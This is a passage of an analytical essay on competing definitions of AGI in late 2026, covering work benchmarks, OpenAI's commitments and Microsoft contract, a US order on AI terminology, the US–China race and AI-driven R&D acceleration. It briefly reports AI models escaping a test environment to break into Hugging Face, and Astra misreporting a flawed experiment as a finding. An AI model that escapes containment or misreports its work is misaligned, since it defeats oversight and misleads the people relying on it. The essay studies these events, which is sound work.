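The number p controls how far the weak scores pull the result down. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati does not pick one value of p but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. For GPT-5, using the first version's scores, the results are:

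| p | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(p) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 58% |

One can average over the range by joining these points with straight lines and finding the average height, which gives the two end values half weight: (0/2 + 0 + 16 + 50 + 58/2) / 4 = 23.75. This is the coherence score of about 24 percent. GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 percent only because Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which would otherwise make the mean zero. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so a zero score cuts the mean by three quarters. The choice of replacement value affects the results substantially, although Fourati considers it too small to matter. With a minimum of 1 percent instead of one millionth, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36 percent.

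The coherence score is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean would rise only 3 points, to 61 percent, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 55 percent. So the measure is good at showing that something essential is missing, but GPT-5's score of 24 percent is a poor guide to how much work remains. Fourati notes that 24 percent is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support for the coherence score, because a different benchmark would have been closer to a different average.

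The equal weights are open to a similar complaint. Nobody has shown that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 60 percent. But the weights and the type of average affect only how far away AGI appears to be, not whether a system qualifies as AGI. A system needs 100 percent to qualify, and each of these averages reaches 100 percent only when all ten abilities do.

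### Tests of paid work

Clients do not care about a worker's profile of abilities as long as the work is good. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 240 finished projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and some cost over $10,000. Each came with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished product.

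An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Trained evaluators then compare the two products and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Agreement among evaluators on their overall judgments was above 94 percent.

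In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $144,000 or so. Many of the failures were far from acceptable. Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that about 46 percent of the rejected submissions fell below a professional standard and about 36 percent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or empty folders.

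Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, more than sixteen times the previous best score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports that result along with scores of about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra, the model that Brockman called AGI, therefore fails on nearly four projects in five.

Each of the 240 projects had its own specialist, and no single freelancer could have done them all, so Fable 5.2's score of 41 percent does not mean that it has 41 percent of a person's ability. Mazeika and colleagues say they compare AI with the remote workforce as a whole, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one educated adult. A second freelancer given the same brief would also sometimes fall short of the first. In other ways the index is easier than real employment, because it leaves out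 physical work, projects that require talking to people, and anything whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that more closely resembled a job, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the criteria it applies to its staff. The best two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still failure, because an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it.

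In one of their examples, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An expert would have to check everything to catch a mistake like that, which could use up much of the time saved.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise on November 17 with newer models, and none of the six met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts,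 and preferred their own output to better human work.

The finding that no model passed any task is a little less damning than it sounds. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try and staff had begun to delegate it. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. Most educated adults would also fall short of a specialist research group's standards. The scores and the kinds of mistakes are better evidence than the number of passes.

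Results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, suggest the same weakness. Models have to work through weeks of artificial project files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, satisfied every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several documents. That score is two model generations old and allows no partial credit, so it probably understates what current models can do.

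### Human tests and moving thresholds

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told IEEE Spectrum in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that "we're building alien beings." If he is right, tests designed for people may be the wrong tests for machines. An intelligence test can be short because people who do well on a few kinds of problem tend to do well on others. Language models do not follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in people. A model could therefore pass every task on a list made for humans and still fail at something nobody had thought to include.

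Such a list can also demand too much. The speed tests of Hendrycks and colleagues include reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. Stephen Hawking, the San Diego group's example, would have lost points on these tests, and a deaf adult would lose most of the 10 points for hearing. Nobody would conclude that either lacked general intelligence. This is a strong objection to requiring all 100 points, but a much weaker one to the complaint about memory. A worker who could remember nothing from the day before would struggle in almost any job, however good their other abilities.

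Another complaint is that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and hoped that a fixed list of abilities would settle the definition. But they also let examiners replace old tests with better ones, which stops developers from training for a known exam but lets a determined sceptic keep raising the standard. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this complaint because its projects and its standard of success were set before the scores rose. There can also be good reasons to change a threshold. People once expected that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could also do most of what humans do, but it turned out that the first ability could arrive years before the second.

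The table compares the main definitions with what systems could do in late 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Late-2026 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ability in several fields, up to expert level in some | Meet it |
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Meet it |
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | At least an unskilled person's level across many mental tasks | Meet it |
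| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | The median skilled adult's level at most mental tasks | Undecided, for want of an agreed list of tasks |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person does | Undecided: Astra nearly perfected the games with adapted software, but they cover few skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Undecided: GPT-5 failed, and the group has published no later scores |
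| Legg, "minimal AGI" | Typical human mental tasks, with no weak points after months of searching | Fail, according to Legg |
| Hassabis | Every human mental ability, including the greatest creativity, and physical skill | Fail, according to Hassabis |
| AGI as most economically valuable work | Doing most paid work at least as well as people | Fail on current evidence: the best model matches freelancers on 41.3 percent of remote projects |

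## The view that no single point marks the finish

GPT-6 Astra is AGI by some definitions and falls well short of it by others. Some people have responded by looking harder for the right definition. Others, including some who are trying to build AGI, have concluded that it does not arrive on a particular day. In the summer of 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to the newsletter The Enlightened Spectator. A few days before the Astra launch he called it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", Hindustan Times reported.

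Brockman had once expected a single big moment, but Siegler quotes him at the launch calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." In his Stratechery interview, Brockman recalled that Alan Turing had trouble defining "intelligent" in 1950 and proposed a test instead. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was also still unsettled.

These are odd positions for the leaders of a company whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They also raise a practical problem, because OpenAI had made two commitments that depended on knowing when AGI was close or had arrived.

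### Why AGI may not be a milestone

The fullest case against treating AGI as an event is *AGI is not a milestone*, which the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in AI Snake Oil in 2025. They wrote it after the economist Tyler Cowen and others had described OpenAI's o3 model as AGI. It starts from the common comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked, and because it changed the war, and then world politics, almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that there is no level of ability that everyone would notice a model passing, and that very little would change on the day it did.

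To show why, they imagine a much better version of o3 that can always find the right web page and download and run any program it needs. Language models are mediocre at chess, but this system would be superhuman because it would download a chess engine. It would outperform people at so many tasks that it would plausibly meet several definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn a skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. A company could therefore announce in good faith that it had built AGI, but the announcement would not help anyone decide what to buy, regulate or guard against.

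The economic argument for this view is that people take a long time to put a technology to use. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt their laws. These changes took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent and was remarkable because it lasted. Workers also move to tasks that machines do not yet do, so the work that AI would have to take over keeps changing.

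Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to the United States and China. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so methods spread quickly and no country can expect to stay far ahead in inventing models. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. If the benefits of AI take decades to arrive, a lead of that size would matter little. Neither it nor AGI would finish the race, and the country that used AI best would gain the most.

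The reaction to Astra fits this argument fairly well, since interest rates barely moved and the developers carried on as before. But Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that spreads as slowly as electricity did. Its sales are still tiny compared with the world economy, so this growth is stronger evidence that adoption can start quickly than that it will finish quickly.

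The essay is less convincing about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to change. Their example is Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "AGI" for the sake of precision. The description includes abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but also things that people would have to permit, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can withhold these permissions however capable the system becomes, so no level of capability makes losing control inevitable. They also expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight.

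In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. A model that is good enough at hacking can turn capability into power without anyone's permission. This is a serious problem for the distinction between capability and power, but it does not restore AGI as the milestone, because a model could have that hacking ability and still fail most tests of general intelligence.

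Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone will find a better definition. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" defines AGI by its effects on the world, and those depend partly on what people let a system do. For example, if society refuses to let AI run large medical experiments on patients, AI cannot replace a medical researcher, however clever it is. Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Nobody can observe that directly, and machines keep passing the tests meant to reveal it. Benchmark scores are easy to observe, but developers then train their models to do well on the benchmarks.

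They call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to such a test than this suggests, but it leaves out work that requires talking to people, where many of the obstacles they describe would come up.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the 2023 essay arguing that AGI was already here. If the newer suggestion is right, there may be no single system to judge. General ability could grow gradually as more agents and people worked together, and no product launch would mark its arrival.

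### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that academic researchers, who have also adopted AGI as a goal, should drop it. Their first objection is that people who disagree about AGI often want different things from AI, but the shared word makes them think they have the same aim. They do not object to all contested words, since decades of argument about what privacy and fairness mean have helped those ideas adapt to new circumstances.

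Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that a vague goal makes for bad science. If researchers do not say in advance what would count as failure, they can present almost any result as progress. Calling a system "general" lets them put off deciding what it is for. When they do choose a definition, they may be guided more by incentives than by scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's emphasis on economic value as an example. They would rather see many specific goals, chosen by people from a wider range of disciplines and communities.

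Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about science has held up well. They were sceptical of the ARC tests because publicity encourages developers to chase high scores, and a year later people were arguing about which of Astra's two scores to believe. But the vague goal has not stopped companies that pursue AGI from getting results, including in mathematics, where nobody disputes what counts as a proof. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

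Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term helps technology companies collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability, and that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. An accusation about motives cannot establish what the machines can do, but it does imply that definitions of AGI will change when business interests change. The history of OpenAI's commitments is a fair test of that implication.

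### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of development would turn into a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

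OpenAI promised to give up the race just when winning seemed to matter most, which few companies would do. Its 2023 paper *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, alongside a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure designed to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The trigger for the promise is much less clear. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to estimate that chance, judge whether the rival's values were good enough, and decide how much work counts as "most". The charter names no outside judge, so the decision would presumably fall to OpenAI, which would have the most to lose if it decided the condition had been met.

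Some forecasts are already above even odds. Legg gave a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which was then only about thirteen months away. But minimal AGI is a different standard from doing most paid work, and he did not say that Google DeepMind would build it. OpenAI could also argue that the promise has lapsed, because it applies only if another project gets close to AGI "before we do", and if Brockman is right about Astra, no other project can. If AGI is still far off, the promise does not apply yet. It would bind OpenAI only if the company accepted that AGI was near and that a suitable rival was ahead.

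Brockman's claim is hard to check against the charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the definition requires both autonomy and ability across many kinds of work, and finds that Astra has moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI has its own test for economic work but did not include it in the launch materials, according to the blog Tech Trenches.

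The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but the company had published a newer set of principles that April. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, because it does not depend on how close anyone is to AGI. But Altman did not promise to stop competing with anyone, and he did not mention the charter or explain whether the new principles replaced it.

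OpenAI has since treated the newer document as its guide. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists the five principles as the ones that direct its work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, went further, arguing that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on common safety standards. The promise to stand aside for a careful rival now seems to mean little in practice, and no rival could sensibly plan around it, although a company could in theory hold this view and still intend to stand aside one day.

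### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The other commitment was a contract with large sums of money at stake. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it needed capital for computing and would raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the history of the condition implied by "pre-AGI", which was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board alone could declare that this had happened.

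OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which would have given it back control of its most valuable technology, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none at all. OpenAI held back mostly because it still needed Microsoft's money and computers. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye", with the investors lamenting that they had agreed to it.

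OpenAI and Microsoft made a further agreement in 2023, with a much more concrete threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not cut it off before then. OpenAI still had an interest in reaching the threshold early, and it could argue that a system was able to earn the money before it had earned it.

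The threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence because profits depend on prices. A cheaper rival could have pushed OpenAI further from AGI under this definition without its models getting any worse. But the threshold was a reasonable way to protect an investment. It is also the best evidence for Hanna and Bender's claim that definitions of AGI suit the economic arrangements of the people who write them.

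In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement as part of a wider restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less would depend on the result than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. But verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its access to confidential research methods (which would otherwise run until 2030), and its exclusive rights to the technology and to selling access to it through Azure, its cloud service.

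OpenAI still gained from an early declaration under these terms, but now had to persuade the panel. Microsoft mostly gained from a late one, though it had some reasons to want AGI sooner. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, which might have risen sharply in value if experts had certified that OpenAI had built AGI. An early declaration would also have lifted a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology. That limit was far above what the leading models of the time required, so it was probably a minor concern. The announcement did not give the definition of AGI that the panel would use, and outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion figure still applied.

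On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On April 27, they announced another deal, in which neither apparently mattered any more. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison cautiously concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman confirmed in September that nothing in the contract depended on AGI any more.

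Under the April deal, neither company gains directly from declaring AGI early or late. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft sooner, and in return got a cap on them and the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, but it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and got an income that a declaration of AGI could not end. The companies had tried relying on a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel of experts, but in the end they found it easier to use dates.

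Tech Trenches counts 129 days between this deal and "Welcome to the AGI era", and argues that use of the term "AGI" follows financial incentives. The dates fit, but they would also fit if Brockman was simply impressed by his company's strongest model so far, as he probably was. The deal did greatly reduce the consequences of his remark. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether OpenAI's president had declared AGI, and OpenAI would have had to give them a clear answer.

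### The order to say "super intelligence"

The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. At the United Nations on September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump called for replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The phrase was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, and researchers use it for something well beyond AGI.

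A week later Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text and says the order aims to improve the technology's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

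The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the old terms. It does not change existing regulations or contracts. For now, "super intelligence" has the definition that federal law gives "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that recommends films would qualify. No system therefore had to pass a test for the United States to officially enter an era of super intelligence.

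Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which must reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order. These include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. They seem hard to turn into a test, since the same descriptions could apply to a musical instrument.

*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the order itself changes very little. The order imposes no duties on private companies and sets no penalties, and only Congress can change the definition in the statute. If Congress did so, existing laws on AI might cover more products, or fewer. The order does not refer to the voluntary safety accord that the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House on the same day.

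The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, soon posted a notice that it was changing its terminology. On October 8 Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and a cost analysis, and might be challenged on free speech grounds. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

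The 60 days ran out on November 28. The order does not require the science adviser to publish his proposal, and it does not appear to have become public by early December. On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on "superintelligence", still using the word in the researchers' sense. People who want to write such limits into American law will have to make clear that they do not mean all AI.

### Vague boundaries and useful thresholds

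People might never agree on when AGI arrived and still be sure, some years later, that it had. No single day turns a child into an adult, but people can still tell that a four-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is an adult. Brockman may have had something like this in mind when he suggested that people would look back on Astra as the beginning.

Kapoor and Narayanan can accept this, because their main claim is that nothing important happens near the boundary. That claim depends on facts about AI and could turn out to be wrong. Recursive self-improvement might speed up progress so sharply that the world would be very different within a few months. They doubt this will happen, because research also depends on computing power, money and data from the real world, but they admit that it is possible and want early warning systems for it. They argue that definitions of AGI are the wrong place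 to look for that warning, because a system could meet one and be nowhere near improving itself, or the other way round.

Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a guide for business leaders, proposes splitting AGI into four thresholds: the ability to reason, the ability to get things done in the world, inner experience, and moral and social behaviour. It finds that AI has reached the first but is still far from the second. Distinguishing reasoning from acting is useful because a system that can act may do more harm than one that can only answer questions. Inner experience is a much less useful threshold because there is no direct test for it.

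Developers still need thresholds. A model's risks may grow smoothly, but its developer must decide whether to release it and cannot wait for philosophers to agree. People also mature gradually, yet the law sets an age at which they become adults. That age is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because a date of birth is easy to check. AGI has no marker that is as easy to check, though some particular abilities come closer to having one.

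When Brockman spoke of the AGI era, a less famous threshold had already affected the release of Astra. OpenAI classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests once it judged that Astra might reach this level, and then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities. According to Business Standard, Astra found and used two unknown flaws during testing in V8, the engine that runs programs inside Google's browser. "Well-protected" is also vague, but testers could learn a great deal by letting the model try to break into such systems, without having to agree on whether it was intelligent.

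Developers set such thresholds only for dangers they have thought of. A model might stay below every one of them and still be dangerous because of how it combines its abilities, which is a good reason to want a general measure as well. In its November statement, OpenAI proposed a series of thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and other tests. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. None of the thresholds would have to be called AGI, and developers could add new ones as they learned more.

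OpenAI concedes that applying these standards would require some judgment. Its contract with Microsoft shows the risk of leaving that judgment to an interested party. Under the old clause, OpenAI could gain by declaring early that it had reached the threshold. If crossing a threshold meant stopping for safety work, every developer would instead have a reason to say that it had not crossed it.

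## The view that the race must be won

People can want to win the race without agreeing on what AGI is. In September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and that he wanted to keep that lead, because "whoever wins AI, wins." He argued that slowing down would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Indian Express reported that he made the same case by phone to Jensen Huang, who put him on speakerphone while on stage at a technology conference.

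### From the slogan to an argument

The argument behind the slogan has three steps. The first country to build very powerful AI will gain a lasting military or economic advantage. A country's rivals will keep working on AI whatever it does. So if a country holds back, a rival will gain that advantage.

The second step has some support. The American developers that called for a slowdown in September released new models within weeks. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. A slowdown by agreement would still be possible if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

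The first step matters more because it sets the stakes. If a lead disappears within a few months, coming second means losing some sales and leaving a country exposed for a while, which might be worth accepting for better safety testing. If a lead lasts forever, even a small risk of losing it could seem too high.

Trump also told Huang that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He could be right about both if AI turns out to be enormously powerful and easy to control. But a system that could give one country lasting military dominance would probably be very good at things like planning attacks and breaking into defended networks, and it could do great damage if it went wrong. Winning the race is therefore worthwhile only if the winner can control the system it has built.

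David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, is mostly suspicious of the people asking for restraint. In April he said Anthropic was very good at product releases and at "scaring people", and he has accused it of regulatory capture, or using fear to get rules that suit it. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, also objects to rules that protect the leading companies, but he supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous abilities. The objection is to letting Anthropic write the rules, so someone could accept it without wanting AI to advance any faster.

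The White House accord of September 29 shows what this view means in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

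### Zuckerberg's argument from self-interest

Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown because, he argues, AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe and aligned, a reason unrelated to China. His example is Muse, an AI agent that Meta delayed over safety concerns. He said Meta did not ask its rivals to wait too, and delayed Muse because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us".

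This is most convincing when the people at risk are the company's own customers. An agent that leaks its users' email will soon lose those users, so Meta gains by fixing it first. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still testing them. Basu cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first such break-ins, and that its executives had dismissed those concerns.

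After its security incidents, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and tightened controls on its research environments, The Indian Express reports. Self-interest therefore led the company to act, but only after the damage was done, which would be too late for a much larger accident. The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date, but one delayed product does not show how much a company would give up for safety, particularly if a rival were about to overtake it.

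### How far ahead the leaders are

Most of the evidence on the size of leads comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each major open-weight release, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a closed model on public sale had matched its score. All the scores come from a single index of benchmarks, so that models from different years can be compared.

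By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Such an estimate can therefore change by a month or more depending on when someone makes it.

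The gap also depends on the subject. In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the overall gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American developers make their models harder to copy.

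These figures call for caution. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set should not be used to judge all past models. Raschka's common scale makes the comparison possible but does not remove this problem. He also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead is probably longer than the public one, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

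GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a lead can disappear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to selected defenders. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the engine that runs programs in Google's browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restrictions on Chinese developers, so it had reasons to make the model look dangerous, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival had caught up with its own product.

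Anthropic did benefit from those four months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This is decent evidence that a short lead is worth having, but it doesn't support the idea that a lead lasts.

### How self-improvement could make a lead permanent

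People who expect future leads to last longer usually cite recursive self-improvement, because the developer with the best model also has the best help in building the next one.

However, this would not necessarily make the lead any longer in months. A rival three months behind with the same methods, staff and chips would go through the same acceleration three months later and stay three months behind, but the gap in ability would grow. If some measure of ability doubled once a year, a three-month lead would put the leader about 19 percent ahead on that measure. If it doubled every month, the leader would score eight times as high as the rival.

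The leader could make its advantage permanent in two ways. It could act before the rival caught up, for example by breaking into the rival's systems or building weapons the rival could not defend against. Or it could keep extending its lead because the rival lacked something it needed to keep up, most likely computing power.

The first way depends on what a government would do with a temporary advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI might be different, since a leader could perhaps disable a rival's laboratories without killing anyone. But the leader would need great confidence in its AI and in its guess about how a nuclear-armed rival would react. Nobody has shown that a lead of a few months would be enough.

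### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second way depends on whether self-improvement has begun and whether it is speeding up one developer more than the others. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, including results from unreleased models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time over that period.

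METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet on its own make very important contributions to model training. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and individual productivity is different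 from the company's productivity.

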